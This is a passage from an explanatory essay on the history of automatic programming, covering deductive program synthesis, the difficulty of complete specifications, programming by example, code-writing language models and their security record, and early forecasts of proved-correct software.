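This proof applies the induction hypothesis to i and 2j instead of i − j and j. That gives numbers q and r such that i = q·2j + r and r is less than 2j. If r is also less than j, the quotient for j is 2q. If not, j fits into r once, so the quotient is 2q + 1 and the remainder is r − j. Dividing a billion by 1 now takes 30 recursive calls, because doubling 1 thirty times gives more than a billion.

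The second proof uses a different kind of induction, in which i stays the same and the difference i − j shrinks from one call to the next. Manna and Waldinger's induction rule doesn't specify which quantity has to shrink, so the prover must find a suitable one during the proof. A prover that tries the simplest possibility first will find repeated subtraction and stop there, since its only task was to find a correct program.

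A specification can also require the program to be fast, but then the proof has to cover the number of steps the program takes, which makes it longer and harder to find. Good algorithms sometimes turned up without being planned. When Manna and Waldinger derived a square-root program in the 1980s, a single resolution step introduced binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates. But nothing in the logic would have led a machine to choose that step over the others available.

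### What undecidability rules out

Alonzo Church and Turing had independently proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it has a proof. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but if there isn't, the search may go on forever.

The same limit applies to program synthesis. Suppose a machine could take any specification and either produce a correct program or correctly report that none exists. We could then give it any program p and ask for a program that returns a number of steps within which p stops. Such a program exists exactly when p stops, because it then only has to return a large enough number. We could therefore tell from the machine's answer whether p stops, and Turing proved that no machine can determine this for every program.

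So no synthesis method can always work. A method might still work for nearly all the specifications people actually write. It is also possible to build a machine that never returns a wrong program but sometimes returns no program. QA3, for example, could stop and report that it had found no proof within its limits of time and memory.

Undecidability therefore does not explain why the research stalled. QA3 failed to write the sorting program because the search took too much computation, even though a proof existed and Green found one. Better methods can reduce the computation needed, though they can't remove the theoretical limit.

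Some kinds of synthesis are decidable but still take an extreme amount of computation. One is reactive synthesis, which produces systems that run indefinitely and respond to their surroundings, such as a controller that shares one printer among several computers. The specification is written in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "every request eventually gets a response" and "two computers never print at once". The controller has to meet these requirements whatever requests arrive. Church posed a version of this problem around 1960, and mathematicians later found a procedure that always determines whether a suitable controller exists and constructs one if it does.

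In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that building a controller from a specification in linear temporal logic, the standard form, is complete for doubly exponential time. In the worst case, the time needed grows roughly like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the specification. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. Checking an existing controller takes much less time, growing only exponentially with the length of the specification. These are worst cases, and researchers have since found restricted kinds of specification that computers can handle much faster.

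### Programming knowledge and human guidance

Because search took so much computation, some researchers gave the machine more of what programmers know. After his work on QA3, Green led the PSI project at Stanford. Users were to describe a program through examples and a conversation in English, and cooperating modules would turn the description into code.

David Barstow's PECOS, the module that wrote the code, had about 400 rules on topics such as storing a set of items and going through them one by one. Each rule made an abstract description slightly more concrete, for example by choosing a list or a table to hold some data. Since several rules often applied, PECOS could produce several versions of the same program. Another module, LIBRA, estimated which version would run fastest, so PSI dealt directly with the problem of slow programs.

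PECOS wrote programs for sorting, simple problems about graphs (networks of connected points) and elementary number theory. Programs like these appear in textbooks and are far smaller than the million-instruction military systems that Green and colleagues wanted to help with in 1983. PECOS also had an easier task than QA3 because it started from an abstract algorithm rather than just a statement of what the output should be. It did not prove its programs correct, so they were only as reliable as its 400 handwritten rules. The rules made the search manageable, but they did not provide the guarantee of correctness that had made deductive synthesis attractive.

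Douglas Smith of the Kestrel Institute, a research organization Green had founded, kept the deduction but let a person make the main decisions. His system, KIDS, used schemas, which are outlines of algorithms with gaps. The divide and conquer schema, for example, splits a problem into parts, solves each part, and combines the results. The user chose a schema, and KIDS deduced what had to go in the gaps.

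In Smith's earlier work on sorting, one decision by the user determines which of two standard algorithms the system derives. If the user chooses to split the list down the middle, the system has to derive a way of merging the sorted halves, and the result is mergesort. If the user chooses instead to combine the sorted parts by placing one after the other, the system has to derive a way of splitting the list so that all the smaller numbers end up in the first part, and the result is quicksort. The user makes this choice because it would be very hard for a prover, which then carries out the many small steps that a person would find tedious.

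In 1990, Smith reported that KIDS had derived dozens of programs. Many of them solved search puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. A person still had to help choose and apply the outline. The user also decided which optimizations to apply and where, and KIDS carried them out automatically. Smith believed that KIDS could become economical for routine programming. He gave no date, and it did not happen. Flener and Popelínský nevertheless called the approach's results "spectacular" and thought it odd that so few logic programming researchers had taken it up.

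The later successes were in narrow fields. In the 1990s, Smith and colleagues used KIDS to derive programs for scheduling military transport. These programs could handle thousands of movements and were much faster than the systems then in use. NASA researchers built Amphion, which used a theorem prover to write programs for planetary scientists. Scientists used these programs to help plan photography for the Cassini mission to Saturn. Amphion kept its proofs short by assembling programs from an existing library of subroutines, so it didn't have to derive, say, the geometry of planetary orbits from scratch.

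In each of these fields, experts first had to write down the relevant facts and definitions in logic. Facts about transport schedules didn't help with photographs of Saturn, so experts had to repeat this work for every new field. Flener and Popelínský noted that early researchers in automatic programming, including Green and Barstow, had already concluded that realistic tasks would require knowledge of both algorithm design and the field in which people would use the program, called domain knowledge. KIDS showed that a machine could use knowledge of algorithm design once somebody had put it into schemas. Domain knowledge was harder to supply in advance, because much of it was in the heads of the people who wanted the program.

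## Why was writing the specification as hard as programming?

If Green had had a theorem prover in 1969 that could find any proof instantly, he could have typed in the specification for sorting and received a sorting program. But a bank that wanted software for a cash machine would have had no specification to type in, and the prover would not have helped it write one.

Rich and Waters used "requirement" for what the user wants, described in the vocabulary of the user's field. A specification describes the same thing in the technical vocabulary of programming. Writing the requirement and translating it into a specification both turned out to involve much of the work that automatic programming was supposed to remove.

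### The cash machine

In the cocktail party description, the user communicates with the system only through the requirement. The system may exploit any choice the requirement leaves open to make the program faster, so every program that meets the requirement must be acceptable to the user. Rich and Waters argued that no requirement can be that complete, and used the example of a cash machine to show why.

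A first description of a cash machine withdrawal is easy to write. The customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount, and the machine dispenses the cash. A complete requirement would also have to give the layout of every screen and printout the customer sees, or at least a way to decide which layouts are acceptable.

Once the bank has settled all that, it must decide what the machine will compare the password with. If that is a central file, the bank must protect the file against fraud by its own staff. It also has to decide how quickly the machine must respond, and whether the machine should do anything about cards that somebody has tampered with.

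A complete requirement would also list every possible error in what the customer types, in the machine, in the bank's central computer and on the lines between them, along with the right response to each. Some of these responses are business decisions, and no theorem prover can work out which one the bank would prefer. If the central computer deducts the money first and the line then fails, the customer may be charged for cash that never came out. If the machine pays out first, the bank may lose the money instead.

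The bank also wants the program to be reasonably efficient. It could set limits on time and memory, but what it really wants is a sensible effort from the programmer. It cares about the price, the delivery date and whether other people can read and change the code, and it would accept a slightly worse result on one of these for a better result on another. Rich and Waters thought it very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to state such trade-offs completely.

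Defenders of complete requirements often compared them to legal contracts. Rich and Waters replied that contracts work only when both sides make a good-faith effort, because either side can always cheat without violating the letter of the contract. Human programmers fill gaps in a requirement with reasonable assumptions, whereas a deductive system accepts whatever program its proof produces. So a gap is more dangerous when a prover writes the program than when a person does.

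### Reading an octal number

Rich and Waters found similar gaps in a much smaller system than a cash machine, their 17-line Pascal function for reading octal numbers. The function returns the value of an octal number, with or without blanks around it, and −1 for any other text. Each place in an octal number is worth eight times the place to its right, so 132 means 1 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 2, or 90.

This description doesn't specify whether the number may have a sign. The Pascal program is written for unsigned numbers because it returns −1 to report failure, and if signs were allowed, −1 could also be a correct answer. The description also omits overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the machine.

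Fixing one gap in a specification can open another, even when each decision looks sensible at the time. Rich and Waters imagined a system that points out the overflow problem, and a user who replies that the function should return −1 in that case. Later the user asks for minus signs to be allowed, and the system warns that −1 no longer always means failure. It could now mean that the text was not an octal number, that the number was too large, or that the text was "−1".

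They also described the function in other notations:

| Notation | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| English | The general idea | Signs, overflow, the type of the output |
| A diagram of states and transitions | Which characters may follow which | Overflow |
| Six examples, such as 132 giving 90 and −17 giving −1 | Those six inputs | Plus signs, leading zeros, letters and much else |
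| A logical formula | Which inputs are valid and, supposedly, their values | Overflow |
| SETL, a very high-level programming language | Everything, including that overflow will occur | Nothing |

The logical formula is the kind of input deductive synthesis needs. Rich and Waters admitted that it was far from obvious that their formula guaranteed the right value, and the version printed in their 1992 report does not. For the text 132, it requires an answer below 8², or 64, which excludes the correct answer of 90. For a single digit such as 5, it accepts any whole number, because its conditions apply only to pairs of different digits. These errors may come from miscopied exponents and inequalities, but a prover would have used the formula as written.

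The SETL version is complete because it is itself a program that a computer can run. Programmers still use this point to argue against generating code from specifications. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the programming blog Haskell for all, uses it against the claim that AI agents can now produce software purely from specification documents. According to the post, one mistake behind this claim is thinking that such documents are simpler than the code.

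### What the listener has to know

People do order software with short descriptions. Rich and Waters explained how with the example of a company that needs a new accounting system. A manager writes a brief request, which can be brief only because it is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent. An accounting expert expands it into a detailed requirement that other accountants could check. A systems analyst, who has to understand both accounting and programming, turns the requirement into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Even the programmer needs to know a little accounting, or the system probably won't work.

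The cocktail party description called for a person who knows nothing about programming to give instructions to a machine that knows nothing about accounting. No exchange between people in this chain is like that. Rich and Waters concluded that a short description works only if the listener knows at least as much about the subject as the speaker, and so can fill in what the speaker left out.

The best evidence for this came from programs that interpret measurements from oil wells. After his work on PECOS, Barstow moved to a research laboratory of the oil services company Schlumberger, where he and his colleagues examined programs that people used every day. Engineers lower instruments into a well to measure properties of the rock, such as its electrical resistivity. The programs use these measurements to estimate, for example, how much of the space in the rock contains water and how much contains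 oil or gas.

These programs were 50 to 200 pages long. Barstow reported in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984) that only about a quarter of the code that did the calculations was for the central formulas. The rest handled special situations, such as a result in which water fills more than 100% of the available space. Research on automatic programming, including his own, had focused mainly on designing algorithms, which he found was not the hard part of this work.

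One of his examples shows what a prover would have missed. The task is to work out the composition of some rock and the water in it from seven equations in seven unknowns. A mathematician could solve them and turn the solution directly into code. But specialists know that two of the equations are only rough approximations. They analyze the solid part of the rock separately, using the more reliable instruments, which leaves them with four equations and five unknowns. Because silt is essentially ground-up quartz, those instruments can't distinguish it from the quartz in the rock, so the specialists treat the two as one material. This removes an unknown and lets them solve the equations.

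A deductive system given only the original seven equations could have produced a program that had a flawless proof but gave unreliable estimates, because nothing in the equations shows which of them to distrust.

Barstow concluded that a system usable by people who don't program must be built for a particular field. His evidence came from one company and one field, and he said only that the same was "probably true" of many others. But choosing a narrow field was not enough. His group built a system that turned equations about rock into working programs, but it was never widely used because it could handle only equations. The knowledge it would have needed also kept changing as researchers did experiments and developed new theories.

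In an earlier project, Balzer and two colleagues built a prototype that accepted partial descriptions and used context to complete them, which they described in *Informality in Program Specifications*. They thought that complete specifications would be hard to write even in a well-designed language. The prototype worked on a few examples, but for a program like those at Schlumberger, the necessary context would have included much of what a specialist knows about rock.

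### Requirements that change

Even an expert listener can't get complete requirements from users who don't yet know what they want. Rich and Waters wrote that users usually start with a vague idea and need to see early versions before they can settle the details. Users also expect the programmer to tell them if relaxing a requirement slightly would allow a much faster program.

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986), a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, thought clients could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, even with an engineer's help. A client may ask for software that works just like the old paper system, but according to Brooks, nobody ever wants exactly that.

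Writing the program can change the requirement too. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gave two examples. A programmer may store a growing pile of items in a fixed-size table, which imposes a size limit nobody asked for. Or a programmer adding a search command to a text editor may reuse a routine that happens to allow wild cards, symbols that stand for any text. The wild cards are useful, so they become part of the specification.

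In their 1983 plan for the Knowledge-Based Software Assistant, Green and colleagues wanted to run the specification itself as a prototype, so that users could try it before anybody produced an efficient program. They expected several rounds of this before users had stated their requirements completely. That assumes the rounds end, which they may not for a system that people use for decades.

Berry and Wing (1984) suggested a different reason why such methods help. Some teams wrote a specification first and others built a prototype first, and both approaches had produced good software. In both cases, the team was thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when it wrote the final program. If this is right, part of the benefit of a specification comes from writing it, and a team that gets one ready-made from a machine would miss that part.

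Balzer's own definition of the field shows how far opinion had moved. In 1973, Balzer had conjectured that users could describe any problem a computer can solve entirely in the terms of their own field, and that the machine could take over from there. Balzer (1985), in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, looked back on nearly fifteen years of work and divided the task into four parts:

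- obtaining a high-level specification
- determining that it is the one the user intended
- translating it, with a person's help, into a lower-level specification
- compiling the lower-level specification automatically

The first two parts come before there is anything for a prover to do.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks gave the most general version of the argument. He called a difficulty essential if it is inherent in the software, such as working out how the parts of a large system depend on each other, and accidental if it comes only from how people produce software at the time, such as having to write in machine code. He believed that the great advances of the past, including high-level languages, had removed accidental difficulties, and that most of the remaining work was essential.

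If accidental tasks take up half of a programmer's time, a tool that eliminates them only doubles productivity. For a tenfold gain, they would have to take up nine tenths. Brooks predicted that no single development in the next ten years would by itself bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity. He was right about automatic programming, since researchers in 1995 were still describing its large gains as yet to come. But he had no measurements of how programmers divided their time and offered the split only as his belief.

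Brooks doubted automatic programming and agreed with Parnas that a user usually has to specify the method of solution, not just the problem. He allowed for exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines or solve differential equations. In these cases, a few parameters can describe the problem, many methods of solution are already known, and explicit rules exist for choosing among them. He found it "hard even to imagine" how such techniques could extend to ordinary software. That was a failure of imagination, because machines now write ordinary software of nearly every kind, though they don't use these techniques.

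His argument about formal verification has held up better. Brooks expected verification to be very important for software like the secure core of an operating system. But he thought much of the work of building a program was debugging the specification, which a proof takes as given. Some people who work with AI agents now report something similar. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* holds that the bottleneck has moved to deciding what should exist and what should never happen. But InfoQ's *When Spec Driven Development Pays Off* found that detailed specifications paid off mainly on hard tasks with many constraints. On easier tasks, most of the apparent benefit came from getting the model to reason before it wrote code.

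Brooks also described how companies could avoid the problem by buying a program that somebody else had already specified. In the 1950s and 1960s, companies refused to buy standard payroll programs because they considered their own requirements too specialized. By the 1980s they were buying them in large numbers. Neither the programs nor the companies' needs had become much simpler, but computers had become cheaper. A company that paid $2 million for a computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for its own payroll program. A company with a $50,000 computer could not, so it changed its payroll procedures to fit the standard program. Many of the old requirements had evidently been preferences that companies could give up when meeting them cost too much.

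### Specifications that are short

Requirements can be complete for some kinds of program, contrary to the claim that they never can be. A sorting program has only two, that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the same items as the input. People sometimes forget one of them. A sample test in *The Specification Spectrum*, a recent guide to checking AI-written code, covers only the first.

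A compiler also has a short specification, that the translated program must behave like the original. Making this precise requires formal definitions of both languages, which can be long. But people only have to write these definitions once, and they then apply to every program in those languages.

The specification for memory safety is even shorter. A program must never read or write outside the memory set aside for it, or use memory it has already given back. The same rule applies to software for cash machines and for oil wells, so the person checking it doesn't need to know about banking or geology.

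Users can rely on a proof that a compiler translates correctly and judge its other qualities by trying it. Rich and Waters could answer that users also want the compiler to be fast and to give helpful error messages, but those are qualities users can judge this way. Incomplete requirements ruled out the cocktail party system, which needed to know everything the user wanted, but they don't prevent anyone from proving a few chosen properties. Such properties leave out most of what matters to the user. For example, a memory-safe cash machine can still pay out twice for one withdrawal.

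Short specifications are possible where the important terms already have exact definitions. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarizes a similar distinction that the software researcher Meir Lehman drew in 1980. Programmers can derive some programs, such as a sorting program, from a specification that formally defines them. An intermediate kind of program addresses problems that people can state exactly but whose solutions have to approximate the real world. A third kind, such as the program in a cash machine, automates a human activity and is embedded in the real world. Once a bank has installed cash machines, customers may start withdrawing smaller amounts more often, and a response time that was acceptable before may cause queues.

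Specifications of business systems are also long because the rules these systems have to follow are arbitrary. Brooks contrasted software engineers with physicists, who can hope to find a few principles behind many facts. A payroll program has to follow tax laws, union agreements and bank formats that different people wrote at different times for different reasons. A better notation won't shorten the specification much, because these rules don't follow from a common principle.

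"The machine must do no harm" is as short as the rule for memory safety, but it is harder to specify. Whether a program has used memory it was not given depends only on what happens inside the computer, while harm depends on people and their circumstances. If a cash machine refuses a large withdrawal at midnight, it protects the customer when a thief has her card and password, but harms her when she urgently needs the money herself. The machine receives the same card, password and amount in both cases, so no rule based only on those inputs can distinguish them.

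In practice a bank sets a daily limit on cash machine withdrawals. The limit is easy to specify, and a proof could show that the machine never exceeds it. But the bank still has to choose the amount, and any amount will be too high for some customers and too low for others.

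## How did machines come to write code after all?

By the early 1990s, researchers could build useful automatic programming systems as long as they gave up direct contact with end users, generality or full automation. Rich and Waters sorted the workable approaches by which one each gave up. Language models have since come closer to offering all three than any earlier system, but their programs don't come with a proof of correctness.

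### Systems that gave something up

Some researchers gave up on end users and built better languages for programmers. In SETL, one such language, a programmer can apply a calculation to every member of a set without deciding how the computer should store the set. The compiler makes that decision, but Rich and Waters thought it only moderately successful at producing efficient code.

Others gave up on full automation and built assistants, such as editors and program analyzers, that helped programmers with parts of the job. Smith's KIDS was also an assistant, because the user chose the outline of the algorithm.

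Systems for people who couldn't program gave up generality. With a screen painter, for example, a user drew a data-entry form and the system generated the code to display it. Spreadsheets were much more successful. Their promoters said that people could get their work done without programmers and without learning to program. Rich and Waters agreed that people could do without programmers, but pointed out that maintaining a complex spreadsheet for years is very much like maintaining a program. They concluded that end users would become programmers.

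NASA's Amphion also gave up generality but still relied on proof. In *AMPHION*, Lowry, Philpot and colleagues described how a scientist used menus to build a diagram of objects such as planets, spacecraft and rays of light, then marked the inputs and outputs. In one diagram, the output was the angle at which sunlight strikes the point on Jupiter closest to the Galileo spacecraft. Amphion turned this diagram into a Fortran program with 19 subroutine calls in 52 seconds. The program accounted for the time light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter and on to the spacecraft. Only four of more than a hundred programs took longer than three minutes to generate.

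Amphion was fast partly because its designers had equipped its theorem prover with tactics specific to combining subroutines. Preparing Amphion for this field took three months of work by an expert on the subroutine library and experts in formal methods. They wrote a domain theory, a set of logical statements about the solar system and the library. Stickel, Waldinger and colleagues wrote in *The deductive composition of astronomical software from subroutine libraries* (1994) that Amphion's programs needed no further verification if the specification, the domain theory and Amphion itself were correct.

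### Programs from examples

Microsoft built a narrow system for a much larger group of users. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) estimated that more than 500 million people used spreadsheets, and studied the online forums where they asked for help. Many wanted to rearrange text, and most described what they wanted by giving examples.

One user wanted to extract the phone numbers from a column of untidy records. An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after the first closing bracket, but some records had no bracket. The expert then suggested taking three characters before the first hyphen and eight after it, which failed on a record containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The third suggestion, to look for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, worked on all the user's records, but exchanges like this could take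 days.

Gulwani's system did the expert's job in a fraction of a second, and Microsoft released it as Flash Fill in Excel 2013. The user types the desired result for one or two rows, and Excel fills in the rest. Flash Fill uses a small programming language that can copy parts of a text, add fixed text, join pieces, repeat steps and distinguish between cases. It finds the programs in this language that give the right results for the user's examples, ranks them, and runs the best one. The search is manageable because the language is limited and because Flash Fill stores one copy of each part that many programs share.

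The ranking matters because a few examples fit a huge number of programs. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wants to add "Mr." to a list of names and types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". More than ten million programs produce this result. The "M" must be fixed text, because there is no "m" in "Roger". But the "r" could be fixed text, the first letter of the name in lower case, or the last letter of the name. If the next name is Simon, these three possibilities give "Mr. Simon", "Ms. Simon" and "Mn. Simon".

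An earlier version of Flash Fill chose the simplest program and needed 4.17 examples per task on average. Singh and Gulwani instead scored each program on features such as the length of each copied piece and whether the text on either side of it was fixed. For example, a single letter between two pieces of fixed text, like the "r" in "Mr.", is probably fixed too. They used machine learning to decide how much each feature counted. In a test on more than 175 tasks, their method reduced the average to 1.48 examples, and one example was enough for 74% of the tasks.

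The top-ranked program can still be wrong. Suppose a user gives one example, extracting "Cambridge" from "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". A program that takes the third word made up of letters gets this right, but returns "Los" for an address in Los Angeles. A program that takes the text between the first two commas handles both addresses, but fails if an address has another comma before an apartment number. The user has to spot the mistake, perhaps in a list of thousands of addresses. A proof would not help, because both programs match the example, which is the only specification the user gave.

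In 1992, Rich and Waters wrote that programming by example "now appears to be of only theoretical interest", because it did not scale to realistic programs. They conceded that it might be useful in a narrow field where the possible programs were already highly restricted. Millions of people later used a feature that fit this exception.

### Learning from existing code

Flash Fill combines a search through a small set of programs with a learned guess about which one the user wants. Language models apply learned guessing to programs of nearly every kind. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. When the text includes published code, along with comments and discussions about it, the model learns to continue a description of a program with the program itself. The user can write the description in ordinary language, and nobody has to write a formal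 specification or a set of programming rules.

The first models of this kind often wrote incorrect programs, so testing became important. In 2021, OpenAI tested an early model, Codex, on 164 small programming problems. Codex solved about 29% of them with one attempt at each. When it had 100 attempts at each, at least one program passed the tests for about 70% of the problems.

Developers now also use tests in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that succeed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models also work as agents that can read a project's files, write code, run it, read the error messages and try again, often for hours.

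Learned prediction helps a machine judge which steps are promising, which the early theorem provers could not do. Green had to supply the idea of sorting numbers by inserting them one at a time, but a language model's training data contains many published programs that use this idea.

Training on so much text also helps language models handle incomplete requirements. The text covers accounting, banking and geology as well as programming, so the models can fill many gaps with the usual choices, as a human programmer would. Users can then correct the result in conversation. But the model's choices are still guesses, and a user who doesn't read the code may never find out about some of them.

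### How much code AI writes

In early 2024, AI systems solved fewer than 14% of a set of real-world coding tasks, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). By late 2025, the best models solved more than 75%.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model succeeds at about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon for software tasks at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours), partly because METR had few tasks that long. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March this already seemed much too low.

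Models have improved further since then. In a November summary, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Progress is less clear on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does in its own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

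AI now writes most of the new code at some leading laboratories. Google (2026) said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. The figure was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Ghosh (2026) reported in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems.

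The share of code that machines write overstates their share of the work, because somebody still has to decide what to build and check the result. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which is much lower than Claude's share of the code.

Figures for the rest of the industry come from surveys. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, 90% of developers used coding agents every week and AI generated 47% of the code. In another survey, by the code-checking company Sonar, technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that these surveys cover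 different kinds of work and that nobody has measured the industry-wide share.

Most of the cocktail party description has therefore come true. Language models accept ordinary language and work in nearly every field, and people with no training can use them to make small programs on their own. For larger systems, companies like Google still give up full automation and have engineers direct the agents and approve the code. Rich and Waters's comparison with a vacuum cleaner still fits this arrangement.

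### What happened to the guarantee

Machines learned to write ordinary software about four decades after the latest date in Simon's forecast, using a method that the researchers of the 1970s had not chosen. This method does not prove that the programs are correct. Coding agents spend much of their time debugging, which Waldinger and Lee had promised their programs would not need.

Dropping the requirement for a proof probably made progress easier. A program is already useful if it handles most inputs correctly, whereas a proof must be complete to guarantee anything. Published code was also plentiful, but very little of it came with a proof. Once proofs weren't required, developers could train models on this code and use tests to tell good attempts from bad ones.

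Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. If the same model writes the program and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. For example, a model that wrongly assumes octal numbers never have a minus sign may write a program that returns −1 for "−17" and a test that expects −1. The program passes the test, although the user wanted −15.

### Security flaws in AI-written code

Ordinary tests can miss security flaws. Suppose a user asks for a web page that looks up customers by name. The program may pass every test even though it copies a visitor's input directly into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name could then read or delete customer records.

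*AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode found in 2025 that AI-generated code passed its security checks only 55% of the time. Despite that title, Veracode's figure does not describe Google's code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites what appears to be the same result, a 45% failure rate, and adds that newer and larger models did no better. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming results. It also chose tasks in which it is easy to introduce a known type of flaw, so the failure rate for ordinary code is probably lower.

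*Securing AI-Generated Code* reports fewer problems in code in use. Of 7,703 files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, whose writers had credited an AI tool, 12.1% had at least one detectable flaw. Automatic scanners miss some flaws and flag some code that has none, so this is only a rough estimate. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that other studies, mostly of older models, found flaws in about 25% to 62% of the code they examined.

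None of these figures shows that AI writes less secure code than people do, because human programmers make the same kinds of mistakes. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that few studies have directly compared the security of human and AI code, and that those studies were small. The figures are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are much better at programming. But Veracode's result is a reason not to assume that security improves automatically with programming ability. Training that rewards a model for passing ordinary tests doesn't reward it for writing code that resists attacks the tests don't include.

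Companies rely on human review to catch these flaws, but AI tools may make reviewers less careful. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

A proof would have caught the flaw in the customer search page only if the specification required the program to treat anything a visitor types as a name, never as a command.

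## How did earlier forecasts of proved-correct software turn out?

Other researchers left programming to people and expected to prove the programs correct. Their forecasts are the closest precedent for forecasts of guarantees about AI, because these researchers also promised certainty about systems that people could build but not fully trust. Most forecasts either failed or had no date. But more than forty years after the first forecast, researchers proved some useful software correct, which prominent critics had called impossible.

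### Proofs instead of debugging

In 1962, John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, proposed that instead of debugging a program, programmers should prove that it meets its specification and have a computer check the proof. *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, his conference paper, describes debugging as trying a program on cases "one hopes are typical" until it seems to work. With proofs, McCarthy wrote, it "should be possible almost to eliminate debugging". He expected computer-checked proofs to need fewer, larger steps, because a computer can do more work checking each step than a person is willing to do.

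McCarthy gave no date. He knew from the logician Kurt Gödel's work that some true statements about programs would have no proof, but he hoped for a theory that was good enough for practical purposes, "like proving that compilers work". In a companion paper, he hoped readers would not be angry about the contrast between the "great expectations" of such a theory and his "meager results". In *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education* (1978), he called it a "continuing disgrace" that people still debugged programs, but admitted that nobody could yet verify large practical ones. He revived his original talk as *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), remarking that he had not given it since 1962.

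The British computer scientist Tony Hoare supplied a practical method in 1969. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. One of his examples divides x by y by repeated subtraction:

```
r := x; q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y; q := q + 1
```

The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop runs. Here the invariant is x = r + y·q, which is true at the start because r is x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds y to y·q, so the sum doesn't change. The loop ends only when r is smaller than y, so q is then the quotient and r is the remainder. Hoare's formal proof took 12 lines.

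If y is 0, this program never stops, but the proof is still valid because P{Q}R requires R to hold only if the program finishes. Hoare pointed this out and called the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

He did not expect proofs of nontrivial programs to become widespread until much more powerful techniques were available, and he thought proving would not be easy even then. But he expected its advantages to "eventually outweigh the difficulties", because errors were becoming more expensive. He also noted that a user could rely fully on a program only if somebody had proved the compiler and the hardware design correct too. His forecast set no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong, but it has not yet come true for most software.

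James King, a student of the computer scientist Robert Floyd, automated part of the work in his 1969 doctoral thesis. *Program Verification*, a later survey, credits him with the first mechanical system for verifying programs. In such systems, the programmer adds statements such as Hoare's invariant to the code, and the system works out which logical statements need proof. For the division program, somebody has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it guarantees the right answer when the loop ends.

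Working out these statements is routine, but Davis and Schwartz (1977) expected proving them to take the most labor, since automatic provers were still weak. Verification thus ran into the same proof-search problem that held up deductive synthesis. King (1971) described his technique as a way to prove that programs "will always execute correctly", but defined correctness relative to an abstract model of the program and its execution.

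### Dijkstra's prediction

In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the boldest forecast with a deadline. He predicted that well before the end of the 1970s, people would need "only a few percent" of the labor to build the kinds of systems that then strained their abilities, and that these systems would be "virtually free of bugs".

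He presented this as "one of the possible futures" and named three conditions for it: people had to recognize the need for more reliable software, they had to have a strong economic reason to produce it, and it had to be technically feasible. He thought the first two conditions were already met. On the third he wrote "I think it might" and gave six arguments. One was that programmers would have far fewer options to consider if they kept to programs that people could easily reason about.

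Dijkstra expected programmers, not machines, to do the proving. Only a theorem prover could enforce some of his rules for writing manageable programs, and he was not sure such a prover could exist, so he left those rules to the programmer's discipline. He wanted programmers to let a program and its proof "grow hand in hand" by first working out what a convincing proof would look like, then writing a program to fit it. This would prevent bugs and save the time spent hunting for them later.

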